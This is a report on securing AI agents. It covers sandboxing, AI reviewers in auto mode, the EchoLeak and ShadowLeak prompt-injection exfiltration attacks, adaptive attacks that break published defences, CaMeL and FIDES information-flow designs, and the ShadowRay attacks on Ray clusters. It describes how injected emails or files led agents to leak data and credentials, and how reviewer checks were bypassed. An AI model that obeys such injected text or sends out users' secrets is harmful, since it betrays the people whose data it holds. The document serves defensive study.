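Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox has to restrict both files and network access. If an agent has no network access but can change any file, it can alter system files to escape the sandbox and reach the network. If it can use the network freely, it can send out any secret it can read. Anthropic's sandbox therefore lets commands change files only in the working folder and connect only to approved addresses. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84 per cent, because the agent no longer had to ask the user before each harmless command.

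A sandbox also works when the model has no reason to be suspicious. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. One step was to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have prevented this, since the instruction came from the user and the model's defences are built around the user's wishes.

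A sandbox must be active before the agent reads anything from the project. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the folder. In the clearest case, if a developer downloaded a stranger's project and opened it for review, a command in the project's settings would run immediately. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to wait for the user's answer before processing those settings.

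Approving an address can also allow too much when anyone can open an account there. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its sandbox allowed those connections. A researcher showed that instructions in a malicious file could make Cowork upload the user's documents to the attacker's Anthropic account, using the attacker's API key. Anthropic now checks that each request carries the session's own token.

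A credential proxy removes the secret from the agent's reach altogether. Claude Code's web version uses one for git, the system that stores and shares source code:

1. The agent receives a limited credential that works only with the proxy.
2. It sends its proposed change to the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox.
3. The proxy checks the credential and confirms that the change is going to the permitted branch, a separate line of work within the project.
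4. The proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

GitHub does the same with the key that agents need to call a model. If Microsoft's test had run behind such a proxy, Claude could have read every environment variable without finding the key. A proxy prevents an attacker from stealing the key and using it later, but an injected agent can still make any request the proxy permits.

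These protections make agents less useful. GitHub describes "a fundamental trade-off between security and utility", because coding agents need compilers, scripts and other tools, and each addition may require more network access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" for similar reasons. Claude Cowork originally ran inside a complete virtual machine, and the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine and kept only the code that the agent executes inside it. Some companies also complained that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

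### Command rules and human approval

Coding agents often ask before they run a command, and users can write rules that approve some commands in advance. A rule that permits one code formatter is fairly safe, but a rule that permits any Python program lets the agent do nearly anything the user can. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of its active command-line users had written a rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5 per cent allowed every command and another 43 per cent had rules nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

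Users approved 97 per cent of the remaining requests, but most were probably harmless, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence because the correct answer was always to refuse. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

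The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue, and it suggests that people should make fewer decisions, each with more at stake. When Claude presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time. A maintainer who approves one release a week is better placed to notice a problem than a developer who approves 50 commands in a morning.

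Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions. This reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages or files the agent has read, so an attacker's text cannot reach it directly. It also does not receive the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence it to approve a bad action. In the experiment, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands.

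Results from other tests vary with the kind of danger. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the reviewer missed 17 per cent. In most of those misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In a later test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three newer Claude models in auto mode. Nearly all the attacks also failed with permission checks off, so the models' own resistance explains most of that result.

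Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but in August he wanted more independent confirmation (Willison, 2026). Later that month the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked about 80 per cent of the time. It led Claude Code to run a harmful file hidden in a download, without relying on any instruction to the model. In a few runs Claude detected the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked its command. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access, and keeping home folders and cloud credentials out of it.

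### What current products switch on by default

| Product | Limits on files and network | Who approves risky actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sandbox introduced as an option | AI reviewer, for new sessions on most plans since 14 August 2026 |
| OpenAI's Codex | Sandbox on, network off | The user, or an AI reviewer if chosen |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Isolated agent behind a firewall, without secrets | Conventional programs that check proposed changes |

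OpenAI says its coding agent, Codex, runs by default in a sandbox that typically confines it to the current project, and that it needs approval to go further. Users can let an AI reviewer give that approval, but OpenAI's *Auto-review* specifies that this does not enlarge the sandbox or turn on the network. If the reviewer misjudges one action, the other limits still apply.

Anthropic has instead made the AI reviewer its main default. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps, and that large organisations would get notice before their default changed. This protects people who would otherwise approve everything, and it requires no setup. But users get the stronger protection only if they know they need it.

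Trajectory Labs measured how well the models and their reviewers resisted manipulation. The results seem to favour Anthropic's approach, since 5.83 per cent of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with its AI reviewer on. But both agents had the same browser tool, so Codex's block on network access for commands probably offered little protection. Maintainers who give their agent a publishing token also need to know what happens when the model and reviewer fail, which the test didn't measure.

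## Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak and designs that contain prompt injection

Office assistants face the same risk as coding agents because they also read strangers' text while having access to private data. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and Teams chats. In June 2025, researchers disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw that let an outsider obtain some of that data by sending a single email. Microsoft had put several safeguards in place, but the attack bypassed all of them.

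### How EchoLeak got data out

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it looks up information before it answers. When an employee asks about a planned merger, for example, Copilot searches the documents and messages the employee can open, then gives a language model the question and the relevant passages. The search includes the employee's inbox, where anyone can add text by sending an email.

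*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how a team at Aim Security exploited this. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The employee doesn't have to open the email. When the employee later asks Copilot a question on a related subject, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The model follows the email's instructions, picks out sensitive information and puts it into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, it sends the information to the attacker.

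The attack crossed four boundaries in turn:

| Boundary | Intended protection | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | A classifier keeps prompt injections away from the model | The email read like ordinary instructions to an employee |
| Material given to the model | None that the model had to obey | The model received the stranger's email and the internal files as one text |
| Copilot's answer | A filter removes links to outside websites | The filter missed some ways of writing a link |
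| The employee's browser | It loads images only from approved addresses | An approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request |

The second boundary matters most. Ravia calls its failure an "LLM scope violation" and considers it a breach of least privilege, because an email from outside the company should have no influence over data from inside it. The other three safeguards were meant to compensate for the model's lack of a trust boundary. Copilot also had all three properties that Meta's Rule of Two advises against combining.

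To Ravia's knowledge, no administrator setting or user caution could have prevented the attack. Customers therefore depended on Microsoft as much as they had in the identity cases, but this time the repair took much longer. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates Aim's report to January 2025 and the full repair to May, after partial work in April. No single check would have solved the problem, unlike the Actor token flaw, which was one missing comparison.

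Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside text, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some situations. The second measure restores a real boundary, but a salesperson whose Copilot excludes outside email can't ask it what a customer wrote last week.

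SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, and Aim knew of no affected customers. This evidence is somewhat better than in the Actor token case because the final version of the attack sent the stolen data through a Microsoft service, so Microsoft could in principle have searched its own logs for signs of the attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

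EchoLeak resembles two other flaws. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, from February 2024, in which a malicious email made the assistant collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link that the victim had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. In ShadowLeak, which researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025, a crafted email led ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to find private data in a Gmail inbox and send it to an attacker's website. The agent visited the website from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen no trace of the visit. OpenAI fixed that flaw in early August. In all three cases, a stranger's email could direct a model that had access to private messages, and the attacks differed only in how the data reached the attacker.

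### Why filters and training give only probable protection

Ravia's team got past Microsoft's classifier by writing an email that never mentioned AI and seemed to address a human reader. Companies send such emails all day. "Please collect the latest project figures" is a normal request from a manager and an attack from a stranger, though the words are the same. A filter that looks only at the words has to guess. It can learn to guess well, but Ravia points out that good collections of real attacks to train it on are scarce. (Aim sells a competing kind of filter.)

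Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how far such guesses hold up. They took twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Some defend against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its maker's rules. The original tests had mostly used a fixed list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead let the attacker study each defence and keep revising the attack, in one of four ways:

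- **Gradients:** calculations on the model's internal numbers suggest which changes of wording will bring it closer to obeying.
- **Reinforcement learning:** an attacking model proposes texts, receives a score for each and learns from the scores.
- **Search:** a model repeatedly rewrites the most successful attempts so far, much as a breeder selects plants.
- **People:** more than 500 participants in an online competition tried to break the defences by hand.

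For most of the twelve defences, attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Two defences that emphasise the user's real request, by marking it out or repeating it, had let through as few as 1 per cent of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but the revised attacks succeeded against them over 95 per cent of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2 per cent to 96 per cent. Attacks got past three of the four separate filters more than 90 per cent of the time, and past the fourth 71 per cent of the time. On selected scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

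These figures show whether a determined attacker will eventually get through, not how likely any one malicious email is to work. The attackers had ample computing power, and the search against the filters could use each filter's confidence level. A stranger emailing a company gets no such feedback, but can often buy the same product and practise on their own account, which narrows the gap between the tests and a real attack. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

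Newer models resist prompt injection better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. Anthropic's figures for the later Opus 4.7 were far lower. The two tests may not be comparable, but a large part of the improvement is probably real. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) shows how much results depend on allowing repeated attempts, using 21 scenarios in which an AI attacker reads each reply and changes its approach. The success rate on the attacker's first turn was between 0 and 1 per cent, so a single-turn test would have made the models look almost invulnerable.

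A company can tolerate a small rate of clumsy summaries, but the same failure rate is harder to accept when a single failure can disclose a merger plan.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, assumes that some injections will deceive the model and tries to make the deception harmless. It develops an idea that Willison proposed in 2023, the use of two models with different privileges. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

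1. A privileged model receives the user's request and nothing else. It writes a plan in the form of a short program, in a restricted version of the programming language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and operates the tools, such as email and file storage.
3. When the program needs to extract something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns a piece of data in a set format, such as a date or an email address.
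4. The interpreter attaches tags to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each use of a tool, a policy, also written as ordinary code, inspects the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or refuses the action.

The privileged model never reads the untrusted text, and the quarantined model can't act on it.

Suppose an employee asks, "Send the draft contract to the address Bob gave in yesterday's meeting notes." The privileged model writes a program with four steps: open the notes, have the quarantined model find Bob's address in them, open the contract, and send it to that address. The notes are in a shared document, and an outside guest has added text to them.

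| What the guest's text attempts | What happens |
|---|---|
| Make the assistant send the customer list too | Nothing, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model has no tools |
| Pass new instructions to the privileged model | Nothing, because the privileged model does not see the answer |
| Replace Bob's address with the guest's own | The quarantined model may return the wrong address, but its tag shows that it came from notes an outsider could edit |

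The outcome in the last case depends on the policy. A policy that allows email to any address would let the contract go to the guest. A stricter policy that accepts only recipients the user named, or those the contract's tag lists as permitted readers, would block the email or require the employee to confirm the address.

The strict policy also interrupts the employee when nobody has tampered with the notes, because the interpreter tracks where the address came from but cannot verify that it is Bob's. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of such systems, includes a similar example in which the message reaches the right person despite an injection, but the recipient's address is still labelled untrusted because a quarantined model took it from untrusted text. The employee has only one address to check, however.

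CaMeL's policies apply to one action at a time, as the program reaches it, so a long task may use a lot of time and paid model calls before a policy blocks its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before anything runs. Their software maps all the paths the program could take and tests rules against each one, for example that no message ever goes to an untrusted recipient. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that path as a counterexample and tries to write a better plan. The map simplifies loops, so the check will reject some safe plans. Rules can also cover a whole task. For example, a security team could require that any incident ticket the agent opens is eventually closed, which CaMeL's own policies can't easily express.

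*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which examines what a company would need to use the design, describes the choice of Python as a weakness. Features that make Python convenient, such as its error handling, make it difficult to prove where information can flow. The paper instead proposes a small, purpose-built language with limited loops and simple conditions.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

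Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think general-purpose agents are unlikely to be reliably safe as long as they depend on the current kind of language model. They ask instead which useful agents people can build now. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six patterns that apply this principle, and CaMeL is an example of the fifth.

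| Pattern | How it works | Example | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A shop's chatbot shows a customer the link to their last order | Nothing through the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside data | "Send today's schedule to my boss" | Change the text of the email |
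| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, and another step combines the answers | Finding this month's invoices | Get its own file counted as an invoice |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model handles untrusted values only by name, without seeing them | Emailing an address found in a document | Supply a false value |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | The schedule again, with a step to format it | Change the text of the email |
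| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's words before the model writes its answer | A customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a discount | Influence the first step, such as a database search |

The first pattern is the safest but makes the least use of the model, which does little more than match a request in ordinary language to an action on a fixed list. The sixth addresses a different attacker, the user, so it would not have helped against EchoLeak, where the user was the victim.

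Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to an email and calendar assistant much like Copilot. They think such an assistant would lose little usefulness by planning first, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. But data can still leak when the assistant follows its plan. Suppose the user says, "Reply to this email with the information the sender is requesting." The assistant plans to search recent emails and then reply. If the sender is an attacker, hidden text can make the assistant look for additional confidential material and put it in the reply, perhaps encoded in characters that the screen doesn't display. A user who reads the draft before sending it might notice nothing.

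CaMeL's tags can catch this because the draft would inherit the restrictions on the emails it drew from, and the sender would not be a permitted reader. The tags would also delay a legitimate reply to a customer until someone approved its release.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by Microsoft researchers (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), develops the theory of such tags in more detail. It presents FIDES, a system that gives every value two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the value, which can be written R(x) for a value x.

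When an agent combines two values, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. It is untrusted if either value was untrusted, and only people who could read both may read it:

R(x combined with y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a sales forecast, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a salary list, then a summary of both may go only to Ben and Carla. Two rules use these labels:

- **Integrity:** the agent may take a consequential action only if the decision and the details rest on trusted data alone.
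- **Confidentiality:** the agent may send x to a group of recipients only if all of them are in R(x).

The first rule stops an injection from starting an action, while the second only limits what the action can disclose. A company can relax the first rule for particular details of an action, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but letting the message quote an untrusted web page.

These rules would stop most of an ordinary agent's work, because once the model reads one stranger's email, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing the email under a name and showing the model only the name. The model can then forward or file the email without reading it. FIDES hides a value only when its label is stricter than that of the conversation so far, so the model still sees harmless values that would be hidden in designs that hide all results.

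Some tasks depend on what an email contains, such as checking the last three emails and creating a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES can have a quarantined model answer only "yes" or "no" to whether there is a meeting request. The planning model reads that answer, which a policy may accept because it carries a single bit of untrusted information. A second quarantined query extracts the date and names, which go into the calendar without the planning model seeing them. An attacker could get a false meeting added to the calendar but could not make the assistant perform a different task.

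The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, is that for any given sequence of tool calls, changing the secret data cannot change what those calls reveal to an outsider. But the secret can still affect which sequence the agent chooses. If an agent orders champagne only when a confidential email confirms a merger, the wine merchant learns something about the email without seeing it. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost every outside action after the agent had read anything private. CaMeL has a similar gap, and its designers demonstrated two such indirect leaks, one of which used an error that the attacker could trigger.

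### What the designs achieve on AgentDojo

Researchers usually compare these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. It measures whether the agent completes the user's task and whether text planted in the data makes the agent carry out an attacker's task. Costa and colleagues ran the benchmark with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The completion rates in the table are for runs without attacks, averaged over the four settings.

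| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label rules | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES with its rules switched off | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with its rules on | 0 | 50% |

The rules stop the attacks, and FIDES recovers some of the usefulness that they remove. With o1, a model better at reasoning, FIDES's lead over an ordinary agent under the same rules grew from about 8 percentage points to 16. Some of the remaining failures are deliberate, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file, such as a bill, and do what it says, which is also what an attacker wants.

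The zeros are less impressive than they look. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every kind of field in which AgentDojo plants an attack, and no company has a list of where attacks will appear in its own data. They also used only one fixed style of attack. By AgentDojo's count, three attacks succeeded against FIDES with its rules on, but the researchers inspected them and judged that none was a real breach. Some only altered a text without affecting the agent's actions.

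CaMeL's reported drop in task completion is smaller. Narisetty and colleagues report that, with OpenAI's o3 model, it completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and that no injection of the kinds it is designed to stop succeeded. It used nearly three times as much text in model calls. The figures for CaMeL and FIDES come from tests with different models and rules, so they don't show which design is better.

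### An adaptive test of rule-based defences

All of these results come from attacks that predate the defence, and Nasr and colleagues had shown that such tests can be misleading. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a defence that checks every tool call against a list of permissions. Conventional code does the checking, but a language model writes the permissions and may widen them after seeing what the tools return. The researchers tried to make the model permit a malicious action by injecting text that described it as a necessary step the user had already authorised.

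In three of AgentDojo's settings, each run three times with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time without a defence. Progent reduced this to 4.2 per cent, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time.

Adaptive attackers may still threaten such systems. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their supposedly stronger attack did worse because its politer wording persuaded the agent less often. They wrote one type of attack by hand, whereas Nasr and colleagues used extensive automated search and hundreds of people. In the office setting every attack failed even without Progent, so only the other two settings provide evidence about whether it works. The defence also cut completed tasks from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent and required about fifteen times as many model calls.

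A better reason to expect rule-based defences to last is that an attacker who fools a model behind a fixed rule must still find a way to do harm with the actions the rule allows. With a filter, fooling it is enough for the attack to succeed. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools on this principle, say the next step is to test an attack that uses only permitted actions.

### What fixed plans and rules cannot express

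*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), a position paper mostly by NVIDIA researchers, argues that a plan made before reading any data fails at much ordinary work. For example, an agent fetching last week's sales may find that the billing service has moved to a new address. A person would look up the new address, but an agent with a fixed plan can only repeat the failed request. Debugging is even harder for such an agent, because each test result determines which file to examine next. AgentDojo hardly measures this difficulty, since only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or permissions along the way.

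Fixed rules have a similar problem. In AgentDojo's bank, CaMeL's policy for sending money requires, roughly, that the recipient's details come from the user. Xiang and colleagues give an example of each kind of mistake this can cause:

- A user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email. The account number is in the bill, so the rule blocks a legitimate payment.
- A user asks the agent to repay Joe for some flowers, and the agent looks up the price online. A malicious web page can inflate the amount, and the rule allows the payment because Joe really is the recipient.

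A designer could add a rule about amounts, but would then have to foresee every other such case. Xiang and colleagues conclude that agents must be able to revise their plans and permissions as they work, and that a model will have to judge some of the revisions. Because an attacker can deceive that model too, Xiang and colleagues would show it only a structured summary of the proposed change, such as the old and new addresses of the billing service, and have it answer one question about the change. They criticise Progent because the model that updates its permissions reads whatever the tools return.

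Their proposal gives up the firm guarantee for every decision that the model makes. They acknowledge this and compare such an agent to a human assistant, who sometimes falls for a trick but does not obey instructions in a random social media post. For a coding agent that has to debug unfamiliar software, this may be the best available option. It is less persuasive for an assistant that mainly finds and summarises company documents, because those tasks seldom need a new plan halfway through.

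Rules and models cannot always determine what a user means. If a user asks for all "urgent" emails, only the user knows whether that means emails about a deadline tomorrow or emails the chief executive has flagged.

### What the guarantees depend on, and who uses them

CaMeL's strongest guarantee is that text in retrieved data cannot add a step to the plan, however persuasive it is. This assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, that the interpreter has no serious bugs, and that nobody has tampered with the tool descriptions. If the user copies a paragraph from an attacker's website into the request, the attacker's text can influence the plan.

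Guarantees about data depend on correct labels and on a check at every point where data can leave the system. A designer could easily overlook one of these points. In EchoLeak, the data left when an employee's browser displayed an answer, which few people would think of as an action. FIDES by default treats answers to the user as harmless, though Costa and colleagues say designers should check them where that assumption is wrong. It was wrong in Copilot, so a version of Copilot that labelled its data but did not check its answers could have leaked the same data.

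None of these designs protects the accuracy of what the user reads. An email containing injected instructions can still make a summary omit an important warning, and an employee who relies on that summary may then take a harmful action themselves.

These designs had begun to reach products by 2026. In May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers building their own agents. Microsoft has also described prototypes for GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. One addresses an attack in which a stranger uses a bug report in a public project to tell the agent to post information from a private one. The private information keeps a label listing who may read it, so posting it in a public comment would break the confidentiality rule. GitHub Agentic Workflows already separates an agent's proposals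 from the programs that carry them out, but it does not track each value in this way.

A developer who adopts FIDES has to decide which sources to trust, and can easily miss one. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the released version treats unlabeled data as trusted, which violates the principle of fail-safe defaults.

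## Ray, an AI computing framework built without a login

Ray is open-source software that spreads AI workloads over many machines. Originally, anyone who could connect to a group of machines running Ray could run programs on them without a password. Ray's makers expected operators to keep strangers out with a firewall or a private network. Doing so would have stopped both large attacks on Ray, so the argument that operators are responsible for safe deployment is much stronger here than in the Microsoft breaches.

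### What the job interface does

Training a large AI model takes more computing power than one machine has. Ray joins many machines into a cluster, in which a head node coordinates the work and worker nodes do most of it. A researcher can use the whole cluster from a laptop:

1. The laptop sends the head node a web request containing a command.
2. The head node starts the command.
3. The resulting program asks Ray for processors and graphics chips, and Ray runs parts of it on the machines that have them.
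4. The researcher follows progress on the dashboard, a web page that also lists earlier jobs and their output.

A program submitted to Ray can usually read the models, datasets and credentials on the machines where it runs. Ray's original design did not check who submitted a job, so a stranger who could reach the dashboard could submit one just as a researcher could. Security engineers call this remote code execution. It is normally among the worst results of an attack, but Ray is designed to run submitted code.

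### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

Researchers at the security firm Bishop Fox reported the missing login and other flaws in August 2023 to Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray and sells a hosted version, according to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*. Five flaws became public that November. Anyscale fixed four and declined to treat the fifth, the missing login, as a vulnerability "or even a bug". The official US record, NVD's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), is still labelled "Disputed", which means the programme behind such records takes neither side.

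Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) defends leaving out a login. One of the four fixed flaws let a malformed web request run code through the dashboard, but anyone able to send that request could already run the same code by submitting an ordinary job, so the flaw gave an attacker no new ability. On this view, the trust boundary surrounds the whole cluster, and the operator has to defend it. Anyscale also feared that a login would offer only "the facade of security". That fear is reasonable, because a login controls who may submit a job but does not stop one job from interfering with another. A company that relied on a login might put its cluster on the open internet, or let teams that should not see each other's data share a cluster.

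Oligo Security, a firm that sells software for detecting attacks on running programs, argued that operators were bound to expose clusters by accident. Ray's own guide for Kubernetes, a common system for managing servers, told people to make the dashboard listen on every network connection the machine had, and many ready-made installation files set it up that way. The people who used these were mostly AI specialists, and industry experts Oligo consulted had never heard of the job interface. Many scanning tools also skip flaws labeled "Disputed", as this one was, so even a careful security team might get no warning.

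When Ray listens on every connection, a firewall can still block outsiders, but it is the only protection. Software in a Kubernetes container often has to listen this way so that other containers can reach it. In *Security best practice for ray tune with on-premise cluster*, a thread on Ray's forum, a user running version 2.6 worried about the lack of a login and could not find a way to restrict which connections Ray used.

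Anyscale is right that a well-isolated cluster doesn't need a login. Its argument is weaker for a cluster with one wrong firewall rule, where a login would matter most. By November 2023 the company had partly accepted this and promised to add a login in a future release as an extra layer of defence.

### The two ShadowRay campaigns

In March 2024 Oligo disclosed that intruders had been using the job interface for months, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. Oligo had found hundreds of compromised clusters, most of which contained cryptocurrency miners or programs that gave the intruders remote control. The earliest trace of the attacks dated from 5 September 2023, almost three months before the flaw became public.

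Oligo's evidence shows that more data was exposed than stolen. The dashboards' job histories recorded intruders copying files of scrambled passwords. The machines also held database passwords, keys for OpenAI and Slack accounts, tokens for the payment company Stripe, and tokens that could overwrite AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. An intruder could have used these to empty accounts or distribute an altered model, but Oligo mostly describes possible uses rather than actual ones.

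Stolen computing power is easier to establish. Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power that might have been compromised were worth almost a billion dollars. This is an estimate of their value, not of their owners' losses. Oligo quoted a rental price of up to $858,480 a year for a single powerful machine, so a few hundred machines at that price would account for a large share of the total.

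On 18 November 2025, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) disclosed a second campaign, run by a different group. The two Oligo researchers think it may have begun in September 2024. The intruders used Ray's scheduling to start their program on every machine in a cluster. They limited it to about 60 per cent of the available processors and disguised their use of graphics chips so that owners would be slower to notice. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent.

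Compromised clusters also searched the internet for other exposed clusters and attacked them, so the campaign spread like the Shai-Hulud worm but without needing a stolen publishing token. The intruders used some machines to flood other websites with traffic and took database credentials from at least one cluster. Lumelsky and Elbaz also found a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets that the intruders could access on another server, but they do not show that anyone copied it.

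Removing the attackers' accounts did little to stop them. They distributed their programs through GitLab, a code-hosting site, until it closed their account on 5 November. They moved to GitHub within days, and when GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they had a new account within two hours. A login would have protected each cluster regardless of where the attackers hosted their programs.

### Counting exposed servers

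The published counts of exposed Ray servers differ so much that they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

| Date | Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Oligo Security | Hundreds | Compromised clusters, each with many machines |
| March 2024 | Censys | 315 | Hosts with an exposed Ray dashboard |
| November 2025 | Lumelsky and Elbaz | Over 200,000, or over 230,000 | Servers that appear to run Ray, including decoys |

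Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) appeared in the same week as Oligo's disclosure, whose headline referred to thousands of compromised servers. Their counts are consistent if Oligo was counting individual machines, since one exposed dashboard may control dozens. The later figures are harder to explain. Lumelsky and Elbaz describe tenfold growth, but a rise from the few thousand servers they remember to 230,000 would be far larger.

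Lumelsky and Elbaz used Shodan, a search engine that contacts machines across the internet and records how they respond. It finds any machine that responds like Ray, including honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers. Honeypots can make up most of the results. SC Media's *Overabundant honeypots present cyber data accuracy challenges* describes a Shodan search that found over 240,000 apparent servers for Confluence, a program for sharing documents within a company, when only about 4,000 were real. If the same proportion held for Ray, their count of 230,000 would shrink to under 4,000. Lumelsky and Elbaz acknowledge that some of the servers they counted are honeypots but do not estimate how many.

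A genuine server may also be reachable but safe if its owner has put another program in front of Ray that requires a password. Censys found a login page on 77 per cent of its hosts, though it does not specify whether those pages protected Ray. Other servers may not have attracted an intruder yet. The count can also understate the exposure, because a single reachable head node may expose a thousand machines and the data of many people.

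To count victims, researchers need evidence from inside each cluster, such as a record of a job submitted by an outsider. Lumelsky and Elbaz had such evidence for some clusters, but they report only that "a portion" of the exposed servers were confirmed as vulnerable or already compromised.

### A web browser inside the trusted network

A second flaw, CVE-2025-62593, let a stranger's web page submit a job to Ray when a developer opened the page on the laptop running Ray. This worked even if Ray accepted connections only from that laptop, which seems to follow Anyscale's advice, because the browser ran on the same laptop.

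According to Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, Anyscale's mistake was to have Ray block browser requests by checking a label that web pages can change in Firefox and Safari. An attacker also had to get around the browser's usual separation between websites, which was possible by making the attacker's site and the developer's copy of Ray appear to share one address. The attacker's command would then run if the developer simply opened the page or saw a malicious advertisement.

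Ray 2.52.0 fixed this in November 2025. On 17 August 2026, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it. Prompt patching would have helped, unlike in the ShadowRay campaigns, where Anyscale offered no patch. But OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) records that the new browser check did not cover delete requests, so a web page could still shut down a service or erase jobs until version 2.54.0. A login protects against both flaws because the page cannot read or guess the token.

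### Token authentication

The login that Anyscale promised in 2023 arrived two years later, also in version 2.52.0. It uses a single secret token shared by every machine in the cluster, and Ray drops any request that does not include it. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, wrote that this made "secure-by-default the new norm" and that users would at first be able to opt out, but the release shipped with the login off and users had to turn it on.

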